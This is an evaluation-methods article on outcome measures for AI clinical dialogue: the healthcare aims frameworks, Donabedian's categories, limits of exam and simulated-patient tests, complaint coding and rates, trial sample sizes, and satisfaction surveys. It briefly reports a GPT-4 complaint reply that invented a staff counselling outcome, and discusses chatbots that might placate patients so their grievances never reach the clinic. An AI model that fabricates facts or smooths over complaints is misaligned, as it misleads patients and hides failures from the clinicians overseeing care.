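# Outcome measures for AI clinical dialogue in real-world care

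## AI clinical dialogue and the aims of health care

AI clinical dialogue is conversation about a patient's health in which an AI system talks with the patient, drafts what the clinician says, or advises the clinician on what to say and do. Most of these systems are large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce replies. To find out whether they improve care, an evaluator has to measure outcomes, meaning what happens to patients, staff or budgets as a result of care. The evaluator has to choose the measures before the system is introduced, follow real patients over time, and compare them with patients who get usual care, the care they would have had without the AI.

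### What the systems do

Some systems interview patients before an appointment. AnCha, for example, collects a patient's history and current complaints. Bisset, Kainkaryam and colleagues (2026) expect such tools to shorten visits by giving the clinician a summary to start from. Their opinion paper, *Shaping the Future of Men's Health*, has authors from the company Bastion Health. Google's research system AMIE has conducted similar interviews in a working clinic.

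Other systems answer patients without a clinician in the exchange. *SIM-UT* (2026) covers three deployments of WhatsApp chatbots for triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care. These chatbots can transfer the conversation to a human clinician. Technology companies also offer health chatbots, such as ChatGPT Health, to the general public.

AI also drafts messages for clinicians. In the patient portal that Bisset and colleagues outline, software sorts each incoming message by type (results, medications, scheduling, general), compares it with the patient's record and drafts a reply. *Artificial intelligence* (Weeks, Lavista Ferres and Weinstein, 2024) already listed replying to clinicians' in-box messages as a current use.

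Finally, a model can advise the clinician during the visit. At Penda Health, a chain of primary-care clinics in Kenya, a model reviews clinicians' decisions as they make them.

The uses differ in who can catch a mistake. A clinician can correct a draft reply if there is time to read it properly. A person using a chatbot alone has to judge the advice without help, and may not know which symptoms to mention. A measure that suits one use can therefore be nearly useless for another. For example, clinician burnout is clearly relevant when AI drafts messages for clinicians, but much less so when a consumer asks a chatbot about a rash.

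Bisset and colleagues argue that AI will serve every major goal of health care at once, but they concede that high-quality prospective comparisons with traditional care "remain in their infancy".

### From three aims to five

The usual list of those goals began with *The Triple Aim* (2008), by Berwick, Nolan and Whittington of the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) in the United States. They proposed that a health system pursue three things together: a better experience of care for individuals, better health for the population, and a lower cost per person. Their opening example was congestive heart failure. Forty percent of patients with the condition on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, were back in hospital within ninety days of discharge, although demonstration projects had shown for years that good management could cut that rate by more than 80 percent.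 Each hospital could blame others for the readmissions, and it earned money from full beds under the payment rules of the time.

That is why the population matters in the definition. Berwick and colleagues wanted a named group of people, such as everyone who calls a certain doctor theirs, and an organisation responsible for all three results in that group. Cost per person is then total spending divided by everyone in the group, including those who never came in. An AI system that makes each consultation cheaper but prompts many more of them could lower the cost per visit while raising the cost per person.

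The three aims can also conflict. A new and effective drug improves care but raises costs, although cutting needless tests can improve care and save money. Prevention may take years to affect either health or spending. Berwick and colleagues called the pursuit of all three "an exercise in balance" and noted that nobody can optimise three quantities at once without setting limits on at least two. They said that the organisation responsible should be sceptical of new technology and that the proponent should carry a strong burden of proof. IHI later issued a handbook by Stiefel and Nolan (2012), *A Guide to Measuring the Triple Aim*.

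The three aims do not include the well-being of the people who provide care. In *From Triple to Quadruple Aim*, Bodenheimer and Sinsky (2014) proposed adding a fourth aim, improving the work life of clinicians and staff. On visits to primary-care practices, they had repeatedly heard that stress among staff was interfering with the other three. They cited a survey in which 46 percent of US physicians had symptoms of burnout (exhaustion, detachment and a reduced sense of accomplishment caused by work), and a finding that physicians at one Veterans Affairs facility spent 49 minutes a day on in-box alerts.

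Most of the paper's evidence consists of associations, such as lower patient satisfaction where staff are unhappy, and these don't show which came first. Its best evidence comes from Group Health Cooperative, an American health system that reformed primary care in the early 2000s to pursue results like those of the triple aim. Burnout rose, quality fell and costs went up. In 2006 it lengthened visits and gave each doctor fewer patients. Burnout then dropped substantially, and quality, patient experience and cost all improved. One organisation without a comparison group is weak evidence, but the case shows how a reform could appear to succeed on the original three aims for a while and then undermine them through its effects on staff.

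In 2015, Sikka, Morath and Leape proposed a second, more demanding version of the fourth aim, which was to improve the experience of providing care. By this they meant joy and meaning in work, or feeling that the daily job matters and feeling successful in it. They considered freedom from physical and psychological harm, including bullying and disrespect, a precondition. Bodenheimer and Sinsky welcomed the idea in a reply to *The Quadruple Aim* (2016) and called it similar to their own. But an AI tool could succeed on one version and not the other. A tool that clears a doctor's in-box might lower exhaustion, which counts as success in the 2014 version. If it also leaves the doctor approving machine-written text all afternoon, the work could become less meaningful, and a burnout score alone might miss that. To measure their version, Sikka and colleagues proposed surveys of engagement and burnout,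 along with counts of injuries at work.

The papers also differ implicitly on whether one aim matters most. Bodenheimer and Sinsky treat population health as the primary goal, with patient experience, cost and staff well-being as means to it, while Berwick and colleagues don't rank the aims. An evaluator who finds happier clinicians but no change in patients' health would report a success if the aims are unranked, but an incomplete result if population health is the primary goal.

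In 2008, equity was not one of the framework's three aims, so policy had to add the constraint that one group's health should not improve at another's expense. In *The Quintuple Aim for Health Care Improvement*, Nundy, Cooper and Mate (2022) made equity a fifth aim. They define health equity as a state in which everyone can reach their full health potential without being held back by social position. They argue that the aim of better population health does not cover equity, because average health can improve while the gap between groups widens, and improvement programmes that ignored disparities have sometimes made them worse. They also argue that breaking down existing results by race or language is not enough and that equity needs its own measures.

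### Structure, process and outcome

The aims describe a health system's goals but don't specify what an evaluator should measure. The standard vocabulary for that is older than the aims. Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (1966, reprinted 2005) divides evidence about quality into structure, process and outcome. Structure is the setting and its equipment, including facilities, staff qualifications, organisation and finance. Process is what clinicians do, for instance whether they took a complete history and had good grounds for the diagnosis. Outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

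Donabedian called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of quality, but he first described their defects. Many things besides medical care affect outcomes, and some outcomes take decades to appear. An evaluator can choose the wrong outcome, such as deaths from a condition that disables people but does not kill them. Even an outcome that seems obviously good can be bad for some patients, depending on how they live. Fixing a dislocated hip in one position was standard treatment, but it could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day on the floor or in the saddle. And a bad outcome does not show where in the chain of care the fault lay.

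Process measures are quicker than outcome measures and show more directly where care went wrong, but they depend on a chosen standard of good practice and usually on the medical record. Donabedian worried that a reviewer who grades care from the record may be grading the record instead. AI makes this worse, because a system that helps write the notes can improve them without improving the care. Structure is the easiest to observe, but its link to process and outcomes is often poorly established. In a later paper, *The quality of care. How can it be assessed?* (1988), he argued that quality cannot be assessed unless these causal links are known.

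The table sorts the main candidate measures for AI clinical dialogue by aim and by Donabedian's categories, extended to staff and budgets.

| Measure | Aim it mainly serves | Kind of measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient complaints | Patient experience | Outcome |
| Patient satisfaction (how patients rate their care) | Patient experience | Outcome |
| Patient experience reports (what patients say happened) | Patient experience | Process, seen from the patient's side |
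| Clinician satisfaction, burnout and resilience | Staff well-being | Outcome |
| Harm to patients from errors | Population health | Outcome |
| Appropriateness of diagnosis, treatment or triage | Population health, if better decisions lead to better health | Process |
| Symptoms, function, hospital admissions, deaths | Population health | Outcome |
| Length of consultation | Cost per person; also staff well-being | Process |
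| Total spending per person | Cost per person | Outcome |
| Gaps between social groups on any of these | Equity | Same kind as the measure compared |

Evaluators rarely measure every part of the quadruple aim. *Asynchronous Telemedicine*, a review of studies of remote care in which patient and clinician do not talk in real time, illustrates this pattern, though it covers telemedicine in general rather than AI dialogue. Of the studies it reviewed, 78.8 percent addressed care quality, 37.5 percent patient satisfaction, 11.5 percent provider well-being, and 8.7 percent the provider's cost of giving the care.

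### Test scores

The most common evidence about language models has been exam results. Donabedian distinguished the care that a group of people actually receives from a provider's capacity to give care, and he allowed that hypothetical test situations could assess capacity. Licensing exams and conversations with simulated patients both measure capacity.

Thirunavukarasu (2023), in *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?*, objected early that researchers were using exam scores as a proxy for clinical ability without checking that the two were correlated. He pointed out that doctors also sit exams, but nobody lets them practise on exam results alone. He wanted randomised trials with illness and death as outcomes. Weeks and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, similarly argued that an AI tool should not be used in the clinic, however accurate the model is, unless it measurably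 advances the quadruple aim on measures chosen beforehand.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) provides the clearest evidence that the proxy can fail. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios that might arise at home, such as a student having a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 members of the British public, recruited online, to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, to use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

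When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose correctly in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

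Bean and colleagues used the transcripts to find where the loss occurred. In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of cases, well below their score without a user, so some of the loss occurred before the model gave any advice. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some of the information the model needed. The rest of the loss came after the models made their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the correct ones. The models also made errors of their own. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

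Some of the gap may be an artefact of the scoring. A response counted as correct if it contained at least one relevant condition, which favours long lists, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. Scoring the course of action avoids this problem, and on that measure the gap was smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant. The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to act as patients, so they did not feel the fear that a real headache can cause.

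More important, the team collected its data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best available. A current model might ask for the missing symptom, which would fix much of the first failure. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether people using them would do better too. So the percentages should not be taken to describe chatbots in late 2026. The finding about method still applies. On 236 exam questions matched to the scenarios, a model could score above 80 percent where people using it scored below 20, and exam accuracy was largely uncorrelated with how people did.

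Newer products have also had trouble with written cases. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health was given descriptions of medical emergencies. In more than half of the cases that needed immediate care, it advised care within 24 to 48 hours. These errors came from the model's own judgement, since no patient had given it a confused account. An evaluation of real use has to detect both errors of judgement and errors caused by confused accounts.

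### Simulated patients

Developers can respond to the problems with exams by testing the conversation itself, with a second language model playing the patient. This method is cheap and harms nobody. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) presents the same clinical case with five personas that differ in medical familiarity, trust, concern for privacy, patience and readiness to volunteer information. The persona changes how the simulated patient talks but not the clinical facts. *TeleMedBench* (2026) likewise gives its simulated patient a fixed script and a separate profile for emotion and style. The simulated users in *SIM-UT* play down their symptoms or argue with the chatbot about the risk.

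Bean and colleagues tested whether simulated users predict what people do by repeating their experiment with an LLM in place of each participant, for 300 conversations in all. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their results also varied little. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action in all ten attempts or in none. If simulated users had predicted real ones perfectly, each extra percentage point in the simulated users' score on a scenario would have corresponded to one extra point in the real users' score. It corresponded to only 0.20 to 0.33 points for the course of action and about zero for naming conditions.

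Their simulated patient was simple, and simulators have improved. In *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026) started from 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot. The patients varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, whereas developers often test on simulated patients who are cooperative and articulate. The team then built a simulator that handles clinical content, emotional state, conversational strategy and communication style separately. Fifteen human graders could tell its conversations from real ones only 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Most of the team work at Verily Health, which has its own consumer health assistant.

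In one study, four LLMs advised five patient personae across 1,164 cases that clinicians had graded for urgency. Communication style alone could significantly alter the triage result. This is a concern for equity as much as for accuracy, since a terse or frightened patient may get different advice than a fluent patient with the same illness.

The better simulator only partly answers the objection from Bean and colleagues. Graders could not tell its transcripts from real ones, which shows that they look realistic but not that a model's score with simulated patients predicts its score with real ones. Checking that requires the kind of side-by-side comparison that Bean and colleagues ran. Simulated conversations also differ from real ones in ways that a reader of a single transcript would not notice, such as their typical length. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed 1,192 messages that patients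 sent to a chatbot in connection with 956 medical visits, and 81.5 percent of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply. Simulated conversations can run to ten turns in *SIM-UT* and to twenty replies from the doctor in *PersonaChatBench*. A system that asks excellent questions on its fourth turn will do little for patients who leave after the first, though the patients in *Directional AI Advice* had a visit at hand and may have had less reason to keep typing than people relying on the chatbot alone.

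Simulation is good for finding faults before anyone gets hurt, and a model that mishandles a frightened simulated patient should not be used with real patients. But simulated patients have no outcomes after the conversation ends. They don't go to the emergency department or decide against it, get better or worse, pay a bill, or complain to the clinic.

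## Patient complaints

Patients complain, unprompted, when they think something went wrong and is worth reporting. Complaints are an obvious candidate for judging AI clinical dialogue because health services already record them and patients sometimes notice failures that the clinic missed. But the number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain, whom the patient blames and what the clinic writes down.

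### From a bad experience to a recorded complaint

Most unhappy patients do not complain. Healthwatch England, which represents users of England's National Health Service (NHS), polled 2,650 adults who had had a poor experience of care. According to Healthwatch Trafford's *NHS complaints system lets people down, warns patient champion* (2025), 56 percent took no action and only 9 percent complained formally. The Independent reported that 19 percent did not know how to complain and 56 percent of those who did complain were dissatisfied with the process.

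One practice manager told Kaffash (*AI, A&G and Amazon Prime*) that many complaints now come from people in their twenties to forties or from relatives of older patients, and that some of those older patients seem uncomfortable with their relatives complaining. The article comes from a white paper on complaints against general practitioners (GPs, the NHS's family doctors). Medical Protection, which defends doctors against complaints and claims, supported the white paper.

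A patient in England has 12 months to complain to the GP practice or to the Integrated Care Board, the local body that commissions care. Many practices fail to mention the board (Davey 2026, *GPs*). A patient who is unhappy with the answer can go to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which investigates only a few of the most serious cases. Concerns about a doctor's fitness to practise go to the regulator, the General Medical Council (GMC). Other patients hire a solicitor or post a Google review, which no official count includes.

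NHS England's *Data on Written Complaints in the NHS, 2024-25* (2025) reports 256,777 written complaints, 6.1 percent more than the year before. Of these, 142,997 concerned GPs and dentists. The official count also includes complaints that patients make orally and staff later write down. However, as Kaffash explains, a practice that resolves an oral complaint by the end of the next working day need not take it any further. A problem that a receptionist sorts out on the phone may therefore not be counted.

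AI makes it harder to choose the denominator for a complaint rate. Suppose a clinic has 10,000 consultations and 10 complaints a year, or 1 per 1,000. It then adds a chatbot that holds another 10,000 conversations a year, and the number of complaints stays the same. If the evaluator counts the conversations as consultations, the rate halves although nothing has improved. Dividing by the number of registered patients avoids this, for the same reason that Berwick and colleagues divided cost by everyone in the population. In a trial, the evaluator also has to follow both groups for the same length of time. Patients have 12 months to complain, so a count taken the week after the trial ends will miss some of the complaints about its last consultations.

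The complaint rate is low whatever the denominator. The Royal College of General Practitioners' *Tackling the GP workload crisis* (2026) reports over 375 million general practice appointments. Dividing the 142,997 complaints by that number gives about 0.4 per 1,000 appointments. This figure is rough, and the true rate for GPs must be lower because the complaint count includes complaints about dentists.

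### Coding a complaint

Counting complaints gives one about parking the same weight as one about a missed cancer. To compare complaints by content, researchers need a coding scheme. Gillespie and Reader, psychologists at the London School of Economics, began by reviewing 59 studies covering 88,069 complaints, according to LSE Business Review (2022). The existing schemes had little in common, and 40 percent did not code safety. In *The Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool*, Gillespie and Reader reduced 729 differently worded codes to seven categories in three domains. They refined the tool on 1,081 letters from a random sample of complaints to NHS organisations.

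The examples in this table come from the tool's manual.

| Domain | Category | Low severity | High severity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinical | Quality | Delay in changing dirty bedding | Patient left in own waste |
| Clinical | Safety | Slight delay in diagnosis | Misdiagnosis of a critical illness |
| Management | Environment | Noisy ward | Severe staff shortages |
| Management | Institutional processes | Difficulty getting through by phone | Refusal to give an appointment |
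| Relationship | Listening | Staff ignored a question | Staff ignored severe distress |
| Relationship | Communication | Short delay in giving test results | Patient received the wrong test results |
| Relationship | Respect and patient rights | Condescending manner | Humiliation over incontinence |

The manual, *Healthcare Complaints Analysis Tool* (Gillespie and Reader, 2015), sets out the procedure. The coder reads the letter once without coding it, then rereads it to look for each category, using the category's definition and a list of typical phrases, such as "I told" or "not taken seriously" for listening. The coder scores each category from 0 (absent) to 3 (high severity). If a category appears several times in a letter, only the most severe instance counts, but a single event can count under several categories. The coder then records the stage of care, details such as who wrote the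 letter, and the harm the patient reports, from 1 (minimal) to 5 (catastrophic), or 0 if the letter gives no information on harm.

Suppose a patient tells an AI intake tool about a serious drug allergy, the clinician prescribes the drug anyway, and nobody returns the patient's calls. The coder would score safety at 3, because the manual lists an overlooked drug allergy as high severity, and would probably score listening at 2 and institutional processes at 1. If the patient spotted the mistake before taking the drug, the harm score would be very low, but the safety score would stay at 3 because severity and harm are separate scales. This is useful for evaluating AI because serious errors are still recorded as serious when the patient avoids harm.

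The scheme leaves unclear how to code failures by AI. Gillespie and Reader distinguish listening (information going from patient to staff) from communication (information going from staff to patient). An AI intake tool could fail at listening, and a tool that drafts replies could fail at communication, but the manual defines these relationship problems as staff behaviour. In the same example, if the software dropped the allergy from its summary, one coder might score a failure of listening, while another might score an IT malfunction, which the manual puts under environment. Evaluators need a rule for such cases before coding starts, and an extra field to record whether AI was involved. The tool has been adapted before; *Identifying hot spots for harm and blind spots across the care pathway* used a version for general practice with different stages of care and different examples of severity.

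To test reliability, Gillespie and Reader gave 14 people with master's-level training in psychology five hours of instruction and had them code the same 125 letters. The coders found an average of 1.94 problems per letter. Their agreement ranged from 0.69 (safety) to 0.91 (respect and patient rights) on a measure where 1 is perfect, but only from 0.48 to 0.61 on a stricter measure. The scores differ because most categories are absent from most letters, so coders can agree often just by marking categories absent. Listening, which matters when evaluating software that takes histories, had the lowest score on the stricter measure.

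The share of complaints that concern communication depends on the scheme. In NHS England's figures for hospital and community services, communications was the largest subject area in 2024-25, with 17.6 percent of new complaints. In general practice, the largest was clinical treatment, with 15.0 percent, so communication had a smaller share than that. These figures may understate how often communication goes wrong, because the average letter in Gillespie and Reader's test raised nearly two problems, and a clerk who files a letter under its main subject can miss the other. Still, even if AI dialogue fixed every communication failure, most complaints would remain unless it also improved clinical decisions or access to care.

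### What complaints reveal about care

Hickson's 2002 study of 645 general and specialist physicians in one large American medical group is the classic evidence that complaints are informative about doctors. It compared all the unsolicited complaints that the group's patient affairs office recorded between January 1992 and March 1998 with each physician's risk management records, which cover possible and actual malpractice claims. Ten percent of the doctors received 50 percent of the complaints, according to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where the study took place. Surgeons with two or more lawsuits or pre-trial settlements had an average of 35.1 complaints, compared with 6.1 for surgeons with none.

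Doctors who see more patients collect more complaints and more claims, but the association between the two held after the researchers adjusted for clinical activity. They also built a statistical model that used a doctor's complaint count, specialty group, clinical activity and sex. Its concordance for lawsuits was 81 percent, meaning that it ranks a doctor with a lawsuit as riskier than a doctor without one about 81 percent of the time. Specialty accounts for some of that accuracy, since 63 percent of surgeons had at least one risk management file, compared with 32 percent of other doctors.

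The study drew complaints and claims from the same six years, so a single bad event could have produced both. Patients who dislike their doctor may also be quicker to sue over the same injury. *Use of Unsolicited Patient Observations to Identify Surgeons With Increased Risk* (2017) addressed this second problem by looking at complications after surgery instead of claims. Patients of surgeons with many past complaints may be at greater risk of complications, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Link Shown Between Unsolicited Patient Complaints, Increased Postsurgical Complications* (2017). This is better evidence that complaints are related to patients' physical outcomes, though surgeons who take on difficult cases might have more complaints and more complications.

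Both studies compare doctors with one another. Neither shows that an intervention that reduces a clinic's complaints also reduces its errors, and evaluators would need evidence of this to use complaints as a proxy for safety. An AI tool that made every reply more courteous could reduce complaints without reducing errors, because patients would forgive more.

Complaints may be more valuable for what individual letters contain. *Patient-centered insights* (2018) describes using Gillespie and Reader's tool to find blind spots, parts of care that staff find hard to observe, such as the periods before admission and after discharge. Much AI dialogue takes place in these periods. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the patient may be the only person who knows both the advice and the result.

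### How the rate can move when care does not

The complaint rate is roughly the rate of poor experiences multiplied by the share that lead to a complaint. That share was 9 percent in the Healthwatch poll. If it rose to 12 percent or fell to 6 percent, complaints would rise or fall by a third with no change in care.

AI dialogue could lower the share, partly because patients may not know whom to blame. Even without AI, they often complain to the wrong organisation. In a survey of 822 GPs reported by Kaffash, 80 percent agreed that they were getting more complaints that were really about hospital or community care. A patient who gets bad advice from a chatbot has to choose whether to complain to the clinic, the doctor or a software company, and may give up. If a doctor signed a message that AI drafted, the patient probably doesn't know that AI was involved.

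A chatbot could also reduce formal complaints by placating patients. For example, a patient types that nobody has called back, the chatbot apologises at length, and the patient feels heard and does not write to the clinic. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman recommends something similar. In its *Learning from complaints* (2026), one hospital trust described "dealing with stuff in the moment", which means clearing up misunderstandings before they become complaints. The fall in complaints is a real improvement if the clinic calls the patient back, but if the chatbot only apologises, the clinic has lost a warning. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by searching the chatbot's transcripts for grievances and checking what happened next, and they should report those grievances alongside the formal complaints.

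A complaint rate per consultation would leave out patients who give up before they see a doctor, who are the people the system served worst. In *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor Because AI "Receptionists" Can't Understanding*, Landymore (2026) reported that some patients in the UK were skipping the doctor because, they complained, an AI receptionist could not understand them. These patients have no consultation, and may never complain formally either.

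The complaint rate can also rise when care is no worse, and there are signs this is happening now. Written complaints to the NHS rose by 24 percent in the decade to 2024-25, according to Healthwatch England's *Urgent reform needed as NHS complaint numbers reach a new high* (2025). Complaints about general practice rose by 71 percent in the four years from 2020/21, after barely changing for several years. Every hospital trust the ombudsman spoke to in 2026 said complaints were rising, in some cases by up to 100 percent.

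AI is part of the explanation, because it makes complaining easier. Kaffash notes that ChatGPT can produce a full-page complaint about a dismissive GP in under ten seconds. One practice manager said that a letter that would normally fill three quarters of a page runs to seven pages when AI writes it. HSJ's *Trusts see surge in AI-generated complaints* reported that hospital trusts have received letters dozens of pages long, with invented information and inaccurate legal arguments. Medical Protection's *Medics seeing surge in AI-generated complaints, says indemnity body* (2026) describes the same trend among its members. Pye's *‘Please complain in your own words’ rather than relying on AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GPs' local committees were circulating guidance that asked patients to complain in their own words. The guidance acknowledges that AI can help people organise their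 thoughts. For someone who struggles to write, AI may be the only way to make a justified complaint.

Nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so it cannot explain the earlier part of the increase in general practice. Real problems with access to care, higher expectations and hostile media coverage may also have contributed. Rosenbaum, in *Generative complaints*, obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaint bodies and found a broad upward trend, but none seemed to have formally analysed AI's contribution. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* also concludes that the causes of rising demand are not well understood. Complaints to the GMC about doctors rose by 25 percent between 2024 and 2025, and the GMC closed 90 percent of them at the first stage. The RCGP pointed out in response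 that the reasons for the rise cannot be determined from the figures alone.

Comparing complaints before and after an AI system is introduced is currently nearly worthless to an evaluator. A clinic that introduced a good system in 2024 could easily have seen complaints rise anyway. Changes in how the NHS collects the data make comparison even harder. NHS England warns that only the national totals for hospital and community services are comparable with earlier years, because the collection was revised after a 2014 consultation.

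A comparison group that runs at the same time solves most of this problem, since patients in both groups can use ChatGPT to write a letter. But if the AI system gives patients a transcript of what they said and the advice they got, they have better material for a complaint than patients who only spoke to a doctor. Some people may also complain because they object to AI on principle.

Counting only upheld complaints would filter out some of the weak ones. In 2024-25, NHS organisations fully upheld 25.0 percent of complaints about hospital and community services and 30.3 percent of those about GPs and dentists. But organisations usually rule on complaints about themselves, and the ombudsman heard of a defensive culture across the NHS. It would be better to have complaints judged by a panel that does not know which group the patient was in. Coding with Gillespie and Reader's tool would not filter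 out weak complaints, because its manual requires coders to take letters at face value. A long AI-written letter with invented details would be coded as several severe problems.

### How many consultations a trial needs

Even a perfect complaint count has a statistical problem, which is that complaints are rare. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives the number of consultations needed in each arm of a trial:

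n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the complaint rate under usual care and p₂ is the rate with the AI system. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 corresponds to 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

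This example assumes a rate of 2 complaints per 1,000 consultations under usual care, which the AI system halves to 1 per 1,000. The first part of the formula is 2.8², or 7.84. The part in square brackets is 0.002 × 0.998 + 0.001 × 0.999, or 0.002995. Dividing that by the square of the difference between the rates, 0.001² or 0.000001, gives 2,995. So n is 7.84 × 2,995, or about 23,500 consultations per arm and 47,000 in total.

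Halving the complaint rate would be an unusually large improvement. To detect a cut of a quarter, from 2 to 1.5 per 1,000, the trial would need about 110,000 consultations per arm. The starting rate of 2 per 1,000 is also high. At 0.38 per 1,000, the rough figure for general practice, detecting a halving would take about 124,000 consultations per arm. At either starting rate, detecting a halving requires enough consultations to expect about 47 complaints under usual care and 23 or 24 with AI.

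The required sample size is even larger, because the formula treats every consultation as independent. Hickson found that a tenth of doctors drew half of the complaints, which suggests that consultations with the same doctor are not independent. If a trial assigns clinicians rather than individual consultations to each arm, the result could depend largely on which arm gets the few doctors who draw the most complaints.

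Small trials that report no complaints provide very little reassurance. When an event does not occur in n cases, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. A pilot with 500 consultations and no complaints is therefore compatible with a true rate as high as 6 per 1,000, which is three times the illustrative rate for usual care.

Routine data could provide the numbers, since a large health system has millions of consultations, but only if the system recorded which of them involved AI. NHS England's *Hospital and Community Health Services Complaints Collection (KO41a)* records the patient's age, the complainant's status, the service area, the subject and the staff member's profession, but has no heading for AI. Until health services add one, evidence on complaints about AI systems will come mostly from press reports like Landymore's, which show that a problem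 exists but not how common it is.

In a trial of ordinary size, researchers should read every complaint and investigate any that involve the AI system. A single letter about an overlooked allergy can justify changing the software, even when a difference of three complaints between the arms is too small to be meaningful.

### Replies written by AI

Health services can also use language models to answer complaints, but success at this task does not show whether AI clinical dialogue leads to fewer complaints.

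*Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution* (Yong, 2024) is the best-known early test of AI replies to patient complaints. Yong's team asked GPT-4 to act as a patient relations manager and answer 19 complaints emailed to a Singapore hospital. They then showed 188 people the AI reply and the hospital's real reply to each complaint, without saying which was which. The AI replies had a median score of 8 out of 10 for appropriateness, empathy, quality and satisfaction. The hospital's replies had a median of 4 for empathy and 5 for the rest. Large majorities preferred the AI replies, though the lead was somewhat smaller for two complaints about disrespectful staff.

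Length explains part of the gap, since the AI replies averaged 238 words and the human replies 76. It doesn't seem to explain all of it, because six AI replies scored higher than the one human reply of similar length. A more serious problem is that the raters, most of whom worked in health care, were not the people who had complained.

The raters also could not check whether the replies were true. GPT-4 was given only the complaint, with no information about what the hospital had done in response. Yet in the example that Yong prints, about a rude receptionist, the AI reply states that the clinic manager has heard about the matter and that the employee has received counselling. The model made this up, although the hospital's own reply shows that it had happened. A current model with access to the hospital's files could avoid this mistake, but one without access might still invent an investigation,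 and the reply would then mislead someone who already distrusts the hospital.

A proper test of AI-written replies to complaints would send them to real complainants, after staff had checked the facts, and count how many people accept the reply and how many take the case to the ombudsman. If a hospital introduced these replies at the same time as AI clinical dialogue, either could cause a fall in ombudsman cases, so evaluators of the dialogue should count complaints when they first arrive.

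## Patient satisfaction and experience

A survey after each visit produces far more data than complaints do, because few patients complain but almost anyone can answer a questionnaire. It also includes patients for whom nothing went wrong. Surveys can measure satisfaction, by asking patients to rate their care ("How satisfied were you with the doctor?"), or experience, by asking them what happened ("Did the doctor explain what the tablets are for?"). Someone who expected very little may be satisfied with a rushed visit in which nobody explained the tablets. Reports of what happened depend less on expectations, though memory and mood still affect them.

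### Three standard questionnaires

The table lists three widely used instruments: the GMC's patient questionnaire, the clinic version of the American CAHPS surveys (Consumer Assessment of Healthcare Providers and Systems), and the NHS Friends and Family Test.

| Questionnaire | What patients answer | Options | Usual score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GMC patient questionnaire | How good the doctor was today at seven things, including listening, explaining and involving the patient in decisions | Poor to very good, in five steps | Average or spread of ratings on each item |
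| CAHPS Clinician & Group Survey | How often in the last six months the clinician explained things clearly, listened carefully, showed respect and spent enough time | Never, sometimes, usually, always | Share of patients who chose "always" |
| NHS Friends and Family Test | How their experience of the service was overall, with space for comments | Very good to very poor, in five steps, or don't know | Share who chose "very good" or "good" |

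Doctors in the UK have used the GMC questionnaire as part of the evidence that they are fit to keep practising. Its items include whether the patient trusts the doctor to be honest and keep information confidential, and whether the patient would be happy to see the same doctor again. Most of the items are ratings. The CAHPS items are closer to reports of experience, although the survey also includes a 0 to 10 rating of the clinician, which analysts usually summarise as the share of patients who chose 9 or 10.

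Counting only the top answers can hide improvement. Suppose 80 of 100 patients say their clinician always listened carefully, 15 say usually and 5 say sometimes. The score is 80. If an AI tool helps the clinician with those last five patients, and they change their answer to "usually", the score is still 80. Evaluators should therefore publish how many patients gave each answer.

CAHPS analysts also adjust scores for patients' age, education and self-rated health, because these affect how people answer regardless of the quality of care. The Friends and Family Test has no such adjustment. Since 2020, patients have been able to answer it at any time and as often as they like, so nobody can calculate a response rate. NHS England advises against using it to compare organisations. It is a poor outcome measure for a trial, although patients' comments can alert a clinic to problems with a chatbot.

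All three instruments predate AI clinical dialogue. If software takes the history and the doctor reads a summary, a patient who rates how well the doctor listened may be rating the software's work, or may give the doctor a lower rating for not asking questions. The CAHPS survey covers six months, so a patient's answers can also combine visits with and without AI. An evaluator can address both problems by asking about one visit, with separate questions about the software and the visit as a whole.

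Most research teams in this field have written their own satisfaction questions. In one trial, "satisfaction" meant how useful a chat was; in another, how a patient felt about an encounter at a reception desk; and in a third, what a user thought of an app. The scores from these trials aren't comparable.

### High scores and missing answers

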